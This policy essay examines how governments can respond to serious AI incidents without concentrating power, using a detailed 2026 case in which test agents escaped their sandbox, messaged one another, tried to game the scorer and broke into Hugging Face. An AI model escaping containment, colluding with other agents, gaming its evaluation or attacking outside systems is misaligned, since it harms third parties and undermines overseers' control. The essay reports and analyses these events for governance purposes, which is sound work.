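# How governments can respond to serious AI incidents without concentrating power

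## What counts as a serious AI incident and what responding involves

AI incident response means noticing that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, then stopping it, finding out why it happened and preventing a repeat. Aviation and nuclear power have long had public bodies for this. The arrangements for advanced AI are new, and incidents in 2026 strained them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance research organisation, recounts how AI agents broke out of test environments into outside companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it run programs, visit websites and move files as well as answer questions.

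A government that wants to respond to such events has to assign the work to an institution. This host institution will then have knowledge of AI systems, and powers over them, that few others have. Most of the disagreement about AI incident response is about which institution should do this work and what should constrain it.

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, grave harm, or escapes the limits its operator set. American state law defines incidents more narrowly. California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". Laws identify these companies by computing power, revenue or spending. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws share one definition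 with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a government that hears only about mass harm learns little it would not have known anyway. They would instead decide whether an event must be reported by how much it changes officials' understanding of the risk.

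Their objection is a good reason to count escapes and near misses. A near miss does no serious harm but creates a foreseeable risk of it. If an agent gets out of a sealed test environment, the seal does not hold, even if the agent touches nothing outside.

Incidents also differ by cause, which affects who should respond. In misuse, a person directs the system toward harm, as when a criminal has an agent break into a bank. The urgent task is finding that person, which police and intelligence services know how to do. In an ordinary malfunction, the system does its assigned job badly. For example, a model might misread scans because a hospital changed its equipment. Product regulators' usual tools, recall and repair, suit that case well. In a loss of control, or control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions, without instruction, that breach the limits or oversight its operator put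 in place. It is harder to decide who should respond to these incidents, because there may be no culprit to arrest. Repairing one copy may not be enough either, since other copies of the model, and other models trained the same way, may behave similarly.

### The tasks of response

Response starts with detection. The operator usually has the best evidence: records of what the agent did, the network traffic it produced, and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Interpreting this evidence takes security analysts who also know how AI agents behave. A company can monitor its own machines without special legal power, but a government can do so only if a statute or an agreement allows it, so public bodies mostly depend on others to notice incidents. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers and from disclosures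 by AI firms, breached companies and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Insiders are another source, and Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for tech workers to report illegal conduct.

Reporting requires less expertise. Someone has to state which model was involved, what it did, when, and whom it affected, and someone else has to be on duty to receive the report. But reporting needs to be a legal duty, because a company that volunteers information invites scrutiny that a silent competitor avoids. A safe harbour, which legally protects those who report promptly and candidly, also addresses this problem. Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice first and the details later if a full report would pull staff away from stopping the harm.

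Judging severity is probably the most demanding task for a government's staff. Arnold and Llerena, drawing on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper, suggest that someone assessing an escaped agent would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the prompt and incentives pushed the agent toward the behaviour, and how its safeguards differed from those on the public version. The same event can be minor or an emergency depending on the answers. To find them, the assessor must see the prompt, the test set-up and often the model itself, and so needs legal power to demand documents and access. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to use such powers since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can also require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million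 or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Containment means stopping the agents, cutting their network connections, cancelling stolen passwords and securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This requires knowing where every copy is running, which usually only the operator knows. A government that wants to act against the operator's wishes needs an emergency order, which is a binding order to restrict or suspend a model because of an imminent danger. A cautious legislature will attach a sunset, a date on which the power or the order lapses unless someone renews it. US lawmakers have proposed that developers include a way to suspend or shut down their models, Tech Policy Press reports. Responders who act too hastily can lose evidence, because wiping a compromised machine to end an intrusion can also destroy the record of it.

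Investigators depend on decisions that other people made in the first hours of an incident. GovAI wants rules that specify which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Investigators need skills in computer forensics and the study of model behaviour. As in any inquiry, they also need legal powers to compel records and to question staff, a right the Commission reserves for itself in AI investigations.

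Correcting a failure requires a finding about its cause, engineers who can change the training or security, and someone with the authority to check that they did. GovAI proposes that developers write plans to fix what failed, that someone follow up on those plans, and that the lessons be shared across the industry. A company has little commercial reason to share those lessons on its own. A government's response capacity consists of the staff, information, legal powers and rehearsed plans that all these tasks require.

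### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. The test, called ExploitGym, ran in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got out through an unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

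OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. From the agents' written reasoning, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for the answers. In either case, nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, which makes this a control incident. Human decisions also contributed to it. Some of the test problems were impossible, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had in some cases rewarded agents for getting around their tools by unintended means.

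The sequence below, which follows OpenAI's report, shows who knew what and when.

| Date (2026) | Who learned what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious scanning of the internal network to an ExploitGym test | They advised that the test need not stop |
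| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found an administrator-level compromise of the package service | They rebuilt the service; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by AI agents of unknown origin | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
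| 20 July | The two companies compared findings and saw that they matched | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model |

The victim discovered the breach, and the operator learned a week after the attack had ended that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack, and supposed it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one without any. The control incident therefore looked like misuse to Hugging Face. Its investigation had found a hostname belonging to OpenAI, but the companies confirmed the connection only when they compared their findings.

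Authorities learned of the incident at different times and from different people. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI discovered its own role, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which cites Reuters. European Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The White House was monitoring the matter after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Congressman Casar (2026) asked whether OpenAI had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency, and OpenAI named none in its reply. California's emergency services office, which receives reports under that state's law, said the hack fell below the reporting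 threshold, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI could have stopped the incident before 8 July, when it already had three sets of warning signs. Its tools raised alerts and staff looked into them, but the company misjudged how serious they were. OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The company has since begun to define which behaviours require escalation and who may order a pause.

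Hugging Face expelled the agents from its own systems two days after detecting them, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But it could not switch off the models. Governments could do even less. The European AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until August, and even a regulator with full emergency powers cannot halt something that the operator has not noticed. A regulator that had heard about the findings of 27 June or 5 July might have acted on them, if its staff could understand what they meant. In this case at least, early reporting and technical judgment look more valuable than a power to order shutdowns.

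Responders can also have very little time to act. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored keys and passwords in OpenAI's own cloud systems after the alert and before the first test was halted.

Several parties investigated. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and used AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI ran an inquiry with the security firm CrowdStrike and gave limited access to Wijk and colleagues from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, reports that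 California's opened an investigation. State attorneys general can compel answers, but their job is to enforce laws on matters such as consumer protection and data security, not to explain why 700 agents joined an attack.

### How response capacity can concentrate power

Without public capacity, the company whose system failed decides most of what outsiders learn. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page account left out the specific prompt it had given the agents. OpenAI also did not release the logs that Casar requested, and it could redact non-public information from the outside investigators' report. It may have had a sound reason for each choice, and it disclosed a good deal more than the law clearly required, but outsiders could not verify those reasons. This is already a case of power concentration,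 in which control over AI gathers in one office, agency or company that others cannot hold in check.

Public capacity would shift some of that control to the state, where it can also become concentrated. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case, in which AI lets a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Their definition has three parts: a group acquires the power, uses it against the majority, and entrenches it. An incident-response office would not meet that definition merely by existing, but it could help someone acquire such power in five ways.

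Responding to AI incidents can concentrate power by giving one office exclusive information. Incident reports reveal what the strongest unreleased models can do and which defences fail against them. If a single office receives those reports, only it can assess how dangerous a model is, and legislators and judges must accept or reject its assessment without being able to check it. The law professor Rozenshtein (2025) points out in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the US Congress already relies on the executive for the information it needs to oversee national security. But there are legitimate reasons to limit who reads the reports. A report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and each additional reader could leak it.

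Discretionary permission puts pressure on companies rather than on overseers. If a developer needs an official's consent to release a model, and no published criteria bind the official, the developer cannot tell what will win approval. It therefore has reason to be agreeable on unrelated matters, perhaps by muting its criticism of the government or handing over data that no law requires, even if the official never asks. The United States had something close to this system in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models and later lifted its restrictions on two AI firms. Yet a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, the company was still seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

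Secrecy goes further than exclusive information, because it forbids those who know from telling anyone and can keep a dispute out of court altogether. Rozenshtein borrows the phrase "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is classification, together with the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from judges. Even an overseer who gains access to the classified information still cannot get a full explanation of the system's decisions. Rozenshtein adds that speed makes the problem worse. In his hypothetical case, a military AI system answers a probe of the electricity grid with a cyberattack and finishes within three minutes. The president hears of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders hear of it from the news.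 Secrecy can concentrate power during incident response because a dangerous AI failure is easily described as a matter of national security.

Temporary powers can also outlast the emergency that justified them. In an emergency, a president can act before Congress reacts, and courts usually defer, although Rozenshtein acknowledges exceptions such as *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. After the crisis passes, the monitoring systems that officials built for it stay in operation, and they are already in place when the next emergency begins. When he gave the lecture in October 2025, the United States had more than 40 national emergencies in force. On his account, such powers were limited in the past because emergencies were rare and came to an end, but he expects AI to supply hostile actors with a steady stream of attacks.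 The Hugging Face breach suggests that an AI emergency may also have no clear last day. On 29 July, four days after halting all use of the research model, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family. An official who wanted to extend an order could always argue that there might be copies nobody had found yet.

The last route, central to Rozenshtein's argument, is the use of AI systems to carry out orders that officials might refuse. The unitary executive theory holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved toward that view. Nearly three million federal employees have limited that control in practice, because they can delay an instruction, misread it or quietly decline to follow it. Rozenshtein argues that AI removes this limit. A model trained on a president's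 speeches, orders and posts could screen every memo for agreement with the president's wishes, and could supply a presidential "opinion" on questions the president has never considered. AI would also expand the president's powers in other ways, such as by automating enforcement of every minor rule and personalising government messages on a mass scale. These powers and tighter control over officials make each other more dangerous, because a president who controls the officials also controls how the powers are used. Stead and Hobbs reach a similar conclusion from the history of rulers, who have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could turn against them.

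Rozenshtein's real example is from 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used a Meta language model to review and classify federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs. That is far short of using a model to govern, and he presents the rest as a forecast, though one he thinks needs no new technology. Incident response gives the forecast some support, because attacks that unfold within hours are a reasonable argument for letting defensive systems act without waiting for an official. The breach counts against the forecast in the short run, because agents that escape their own developer's limits would be unreliable for a president too. That unreliability offers less protection as developers get better at making AI systems obey, which is also necessary to prevent the next control incident.

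## The case for gathering information before granting new powers

Governments could reduce several of these risks by gathering information first and taking new powers only if later evidence justifies them. Winter and Bullock (2026) make this case at length in *Radical Optionality*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They use "optionality" to mean keeping as many courses of action open as possible.

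### The argument for preparing first

Winter and Bullock begin with four premises. The first is that transformative AI, which they define as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. They do not defend this premise, and ask only that readers accept it as a real possibility. The other three are that nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do or how best to govern it, that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building an institution that can provide this oversight takes years.

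Because so much is unknown, they think governments should not write detailed rules yet. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Mistaken rules are also hard to undo. But they reject leaving AI to the market, since few people would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to the market. If officials wait until the danger is obvious to start recruiting experts, it will probably be too late for a measured response. So they want governments to prepare now but mostly hold off on restricting what companies build.

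Winter and Bullock argue that gathering information takes little effort today, citing a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to report the results of their safety tests and the measures protecting their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details but accepted the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

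An agency needs practice to use information, so the same information becomes more valuable as its staff gain experience. Staff who have handled reports for years know how to keep them secure and which details matter. If an agency starts collecting reports during an emergency, its staff have to learn this while handling other people's trade secrets. Winter and Bullock also expect a well-informed government to respond less harshly, presumably because it can address only the actual fault.

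The proposal is "radical" in that Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, quotes a version that says "extraordinary" instead of "almost unlimited".) They reason that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is still worthwhile if it has a 5 percent chance of improving so large a transition. This reasoning works better for money than for political capital. By their count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a reporting statute has to compete with every other bill. The same reasoning also applies to small risks, since a 5 percent chance that a new office helps a government entrench itself would be a serious drawback.

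Winter and Bullock accept a version of that point, which is why they leave expanded emergency powers off their list. Their example is a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. They think the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. The measures it took or threatened included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. A president might need to do those things in a real emergency, but Winter and Bullock know of no way to grant the power without risking its abuse.

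Expert opinion gives the approach some support. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US specialists over three rounds about 11 kinds of measure. The specialists rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least. But they were unenthusiastic about most of the measures, and they answered in early 2025, before the control incidents of 2026 could affect their views on what was feasible.

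### What governments would build

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) take a similar view in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They recommend that the US government develop three capacities: situational awareness (detecting and understanding new AI capabilities and risks), policy agility (changing rules quickly when a risk materialises) and incident response (containing the damage from an incident and learning from it). In all three areas, they mostly propose staff, plans and channels of communication, with few new powers over companies.

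A transparency requirement makes companies publish information so that academics and civil society groups can check it. A reporting requirement makes companies send more sensitive details to a government agency. Winter and Bullock want both, followed by audits that assess whether each company has adequate safety policies and follows them.

When Egan and colleagues wrote, the US government relied on companies to volunteer information, and they gave two reasons to doubt that this would last. First, Anthropic was criticised for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models. Second, another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers,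 because of the risk of liability and regulation. Sharing information can therefore harm a company even when it takes little effort. Egan and colleagues asked the White House to draw up a plan for mandatory reporting in case voluntary disclosure failed.

Eight months later, after the Hugging Face breach, CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) called outright for mandatory reporting, including of incidents involving unreleased models. It cited an OpenAI employee who had told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening at the company for a while. This is roughly how an information-first strategy should work, with new evidence leading to a stronger duty to report. Legislation was slower, and a bill to create such a duty, the AI Incident Reporting Act, had reached the House of Representatives only in June.

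Whistleblower protections can forbid a company to punish an employee who warns a designated agency about a danger. General whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, which leaves a gap in the AI industry because it has few rules. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. California's frontier AI law protects disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only by staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in April 2026, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. US railway workers already have comparable protection.

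Contracts can silence employees too. Egan and colleagues write that anonymous OpenAI staff complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 about agreements that required them to tell the company if they contacted regulators. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements after a public backlash.

In the Hugging Face case, a team at OpenAI noticed the first signs in May. A protected reporting channel might have helped, but only if someone on that team had thought the signs were alarming enough to report.

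An agency also needs technical staff who can interpret the information it receives. In the US, this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body. CNAS put CAISI's annual funding at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Egan and colleagues drew up a budget of $59.2 million that would cover 100 staff, including ten cyber and ten biology specialists, and $5 million of computing. Pay is another obstacle. The best-paid evaluation job in the 2025 budget request of CAISI's parent agency paid $164,000, while OpenAI offered $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for a similar role. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

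RAND, a US research organisation, has rehearsed a loss of control of AI with people playing the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the two-hour exercise. In the first turn, the players faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

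The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so finding the source quickly mattered more to them than almost anything else. Hugging Face had the same difficulty on a small scale when it could not tell whose agents had broken in. The players also wanted analysts who could examine an unfamiliar model fast, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They believed the United States had not thought through such a plan. Many doubted that any response would work once rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario supposed. An exercise like this helps with planning by showing what officials would want in a crisis, but it cannot test whether those measures would work.

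Exercises can also produce lasting guidance. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two on AI in 2024. The first brought the FBI and the National Security Agency together with companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. CISA used the results to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies can share information about AI security incidents.

Egan and colleagues propose preparing "policy playbooks" before an incident, because an ordinary federal regulation can take two to three years. For each kind of danger, the playbooks would list which legal powers the government already has and which decision makers need to be informed. Someone also has to keep the plans current. The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantive revision.

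A more basic problem with plans for a loss of control is that nobody has agreed when to use them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* begins to fill this gap with graded warning levels, up to a fifth at which corrective measures no longer work. But Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, so a plan that waits for unmistakable signs could start too late.

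Little work addresses how to respond to a serious AI incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for doing so, notes that research has concentrated on prevention. The Future Society, a policy organisation, observes that although reporting laws exist, the US has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Chinese authorities now class AI incidents with epidemics and natural disasters as possible catastrophes and require reports, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, judge the country's preparation for an AI emergency underdeveloped.

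### A three-phase incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) connects reporting to response in a single legal scheme that borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, support this with the narrower claim that it cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws, and support that claim with a study of novices working with and without the model. A reportable incident is then any event that weakens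 a claim in the case.

Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition, which covers events that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. A developer's night staff may be unable to judge what is plausible at a water plant, but they can compare an event with claims the company has already written down. Ortega's preferred definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024, the operator of a Connecticut nuclear plant had to notify its regulator that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

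Developers could avoid reports by claiming very little, as Ortega admits. He suggests that the agency might review each case before release to make sure it includes broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Such a review could come to resemble a licence if developers had to wait for the agency's approval.

The rapid response phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify the agency within 24 hours and briefly describe what happened, the effects, and its response so far. US laboratories have the same deadline when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. If the harm is still spreading, the agency coordinates the companies and public bodies that can stop it. In the worst cases, Ortega expects the government to use emergency powers it already has.

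In the final phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses", the agency can investigate the cause. It can demand documents, records of the model's inputs and outputs, and some access to the model's internal workings. It also gets a "security-strengthening authority", which requires developers to make the changes it recommends.

In his worked example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them, so it recognises this as an incident and reports it after six hours. The agency warns the grid and passes the criminal's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, it starts an investigation and finds that the criminal used a new technique to get past the filter that screens requests. It then orders this developer, and any others whose national security cases omit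 such emails, to address them. It also orders developers to test future models against a new set of attacks before release.

With those orders, the agency goes beyond gathering information and coordinating other people's work. It decides what companies must do before they release their next model, including companies that have had no incident. Ortega leaves open how to keep such demands proportionate, when the agency should investigate or enforce, and whether it would have the technical skill. Without criteria, officials could grant or withhold permission at their discretion, which would make companies anxious to please them. Not all of his precedents support having one body both investigate and give orders. The US nuclear regulator investigates accidents and also writes rules, but in aviation one agency investigates and another regulates. A cautious government could adopt everything up to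 and including the investigation and wait before adding the power to give orders, though it would then have to rely on companies to act on the findings.

The scheme would also not have covered part of the Hugging Face breach. Ortega limits it to publicly released systems, so OpenAI's unreleased research model would have had no case that the agents' behaviour could weaken. He notes, however, that developers could write cases for internal systems.

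### How far information can replace authority

Timely information is of little use if no official has the authority to act on it. Egan and colleagues concede that awareness alone is not enough, and they found large gaps in existing US powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents have invoked in most declared emergencies, applies only to threats that come at least substantially from abroad. CISA's emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies and firms that run systems for the government. The key powers of the Defense Production Act had expired when Egan and colleagues wrote in November 2025. None of these offers an obvious way to stop an American developer's AI agents running on the developer's own machines. Writing a playbook would expose that gap before an emergency, but Congress would have to fill it.

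That gap made little difference in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI stopped the tests itself once it took an alert seriously. It would matter more if a developer understood the danger and carried on anyway, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge that an industry consortium could not legally force a defector to comply. They favour conditional rules, which a legislature or agency writes now and which take effect only when a specified event occurs. But the missing thresholds that Somani and colleagues describe are an obstacle here too. Drafters could set the trigger so low that the rule applies almost at once, or so high that it may apply only after the damage is done.

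Waiting may also make the eventual powers broader. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, and a legislature that has postponed the question until a crisis will have little time to debate limits. Egan and colleagues note that the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, took just over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature. Winter and Bullock reply that ignorance leads to overreaction, and that a prepared government would have alternatives to a sudden, secretive state takeover of AI development. Knowledge does let officials choose a narrow measure, but it does not stop them from choosing a broad one, and a carefully limited statute passed in calmer times might. However, officials can misuse an early statute before any crisis occurs, as Winter and Bullock think they misused existing powers against Anthropic.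 Someone who worries more about misuse by current officials than about overreaction in a future crisis therefore has reason to wait.

The remaining objection is that collected information is a form of power, especially if only one agency holds it. Winter and Bullock take concentration of power seriously but argue that some capacities help governments protect citizens more than they help governments threaten them. They think an agency that is very good at testing models for danger is unlikely to become a tool of repression. They would also require governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies.

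White House supervision offers little protection if the president is the person who might abuse the information, so much of the protection has to come from Congress. Egan and colleagues would have the executive send Congress a quarterly report on AI and national security, with unclassified versions for the public. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* goes further and recommends that legislatures and courts use AI more, along with tools for auditing an automated government. Public transparency rules also help, because they make some facts available without relying on any agency to release them. The most sensitive reports would stay secret under all these proposals, and Congress would still depend on the executive to describe them accurately.

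## The case for a response led by the White House and security agencies

Preparing first and granting powers later leaves open who should act if a dangerous model appears next week. In the United States, the president and the security agencies have taken on that job, mostly using powers Congress gave them for other purposes.

### What the executive can offer

The executive branch can act fast. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company announced the same day that it was switching both off. Neither Congress nor an agency that first had to write a regulation could have acted that quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so an official who had to ask for new authority during it would have received it too late.

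The executive branch also knows things that companies do not. OpenAI itself writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, its secure computing facilities or its expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Such knowledge can reveal how urgent an incident is. Suppose researchers find a way around a model's safeguards. If nobody else knows the method, the developer has time to repair the model, but if a foreign intelligence service is already using it, the developer may have only hours. Intelligence agencies are much more likely than the developer to find out which is true. Players in RAND's exercises also wanted to know who was behind the attack before they chose a response.

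Many of the serious incidents of 2026 were break-ins, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, knows a great deal about them. The security agencies are also gaining experience with the models themselves. Eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Department of War's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). CAISI, the obvious civilian alternative, has only a small budget. But these points support a role for the NSA more than for the executive branch in general. Defense One (2026) reported that the US Tech Force, a federal programme that began recruiting cyber specialists in December 2025, had hired just ten people by late May.

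Some of the necessary powers already exist. Egan and colleagues found large gaps in US emergency law, which export controls partly fill. The Commerce Department can use these controls to tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs a licence before sharing a technology with foreigners. Federal criminal law also forbids breaking into computers. However, an export licence only controls who may receive a model, so it gives officials no obvious way to stop a developer's agents from attacking another company during a test, as happened to Hugging Face.

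Finally, someone has to settle disputes between agencies. The NSA might want a model withdrawn while the Commerce Department wants to keep an American product on sale. A president can choose between them quickly, and voters then know who is responsible. This accountability works only if voters learn what the president decided and why, and secrecy makes that harder.

### The arrangement in the United States

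On 21 May 2026, President Trump refused to sign a draft executive order on AI. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. The draft would have let developers voluntarily show their models to the government up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, shortened this to 30 days.

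The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the NSA a central role. Agencies must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

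The order does not address incident reporting, and its 30-day window starts only when a developer plans a release. Officials would therefore have had no scheduled chance to examine the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The service also warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

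Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September, after the summer's control incidents. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended), give oversight staff enough authority, accept independent assessments, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the document "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but noted that it left other questions unanswered.

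Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, chairs the group. He leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which are far outside an intelligence chief's usual work.

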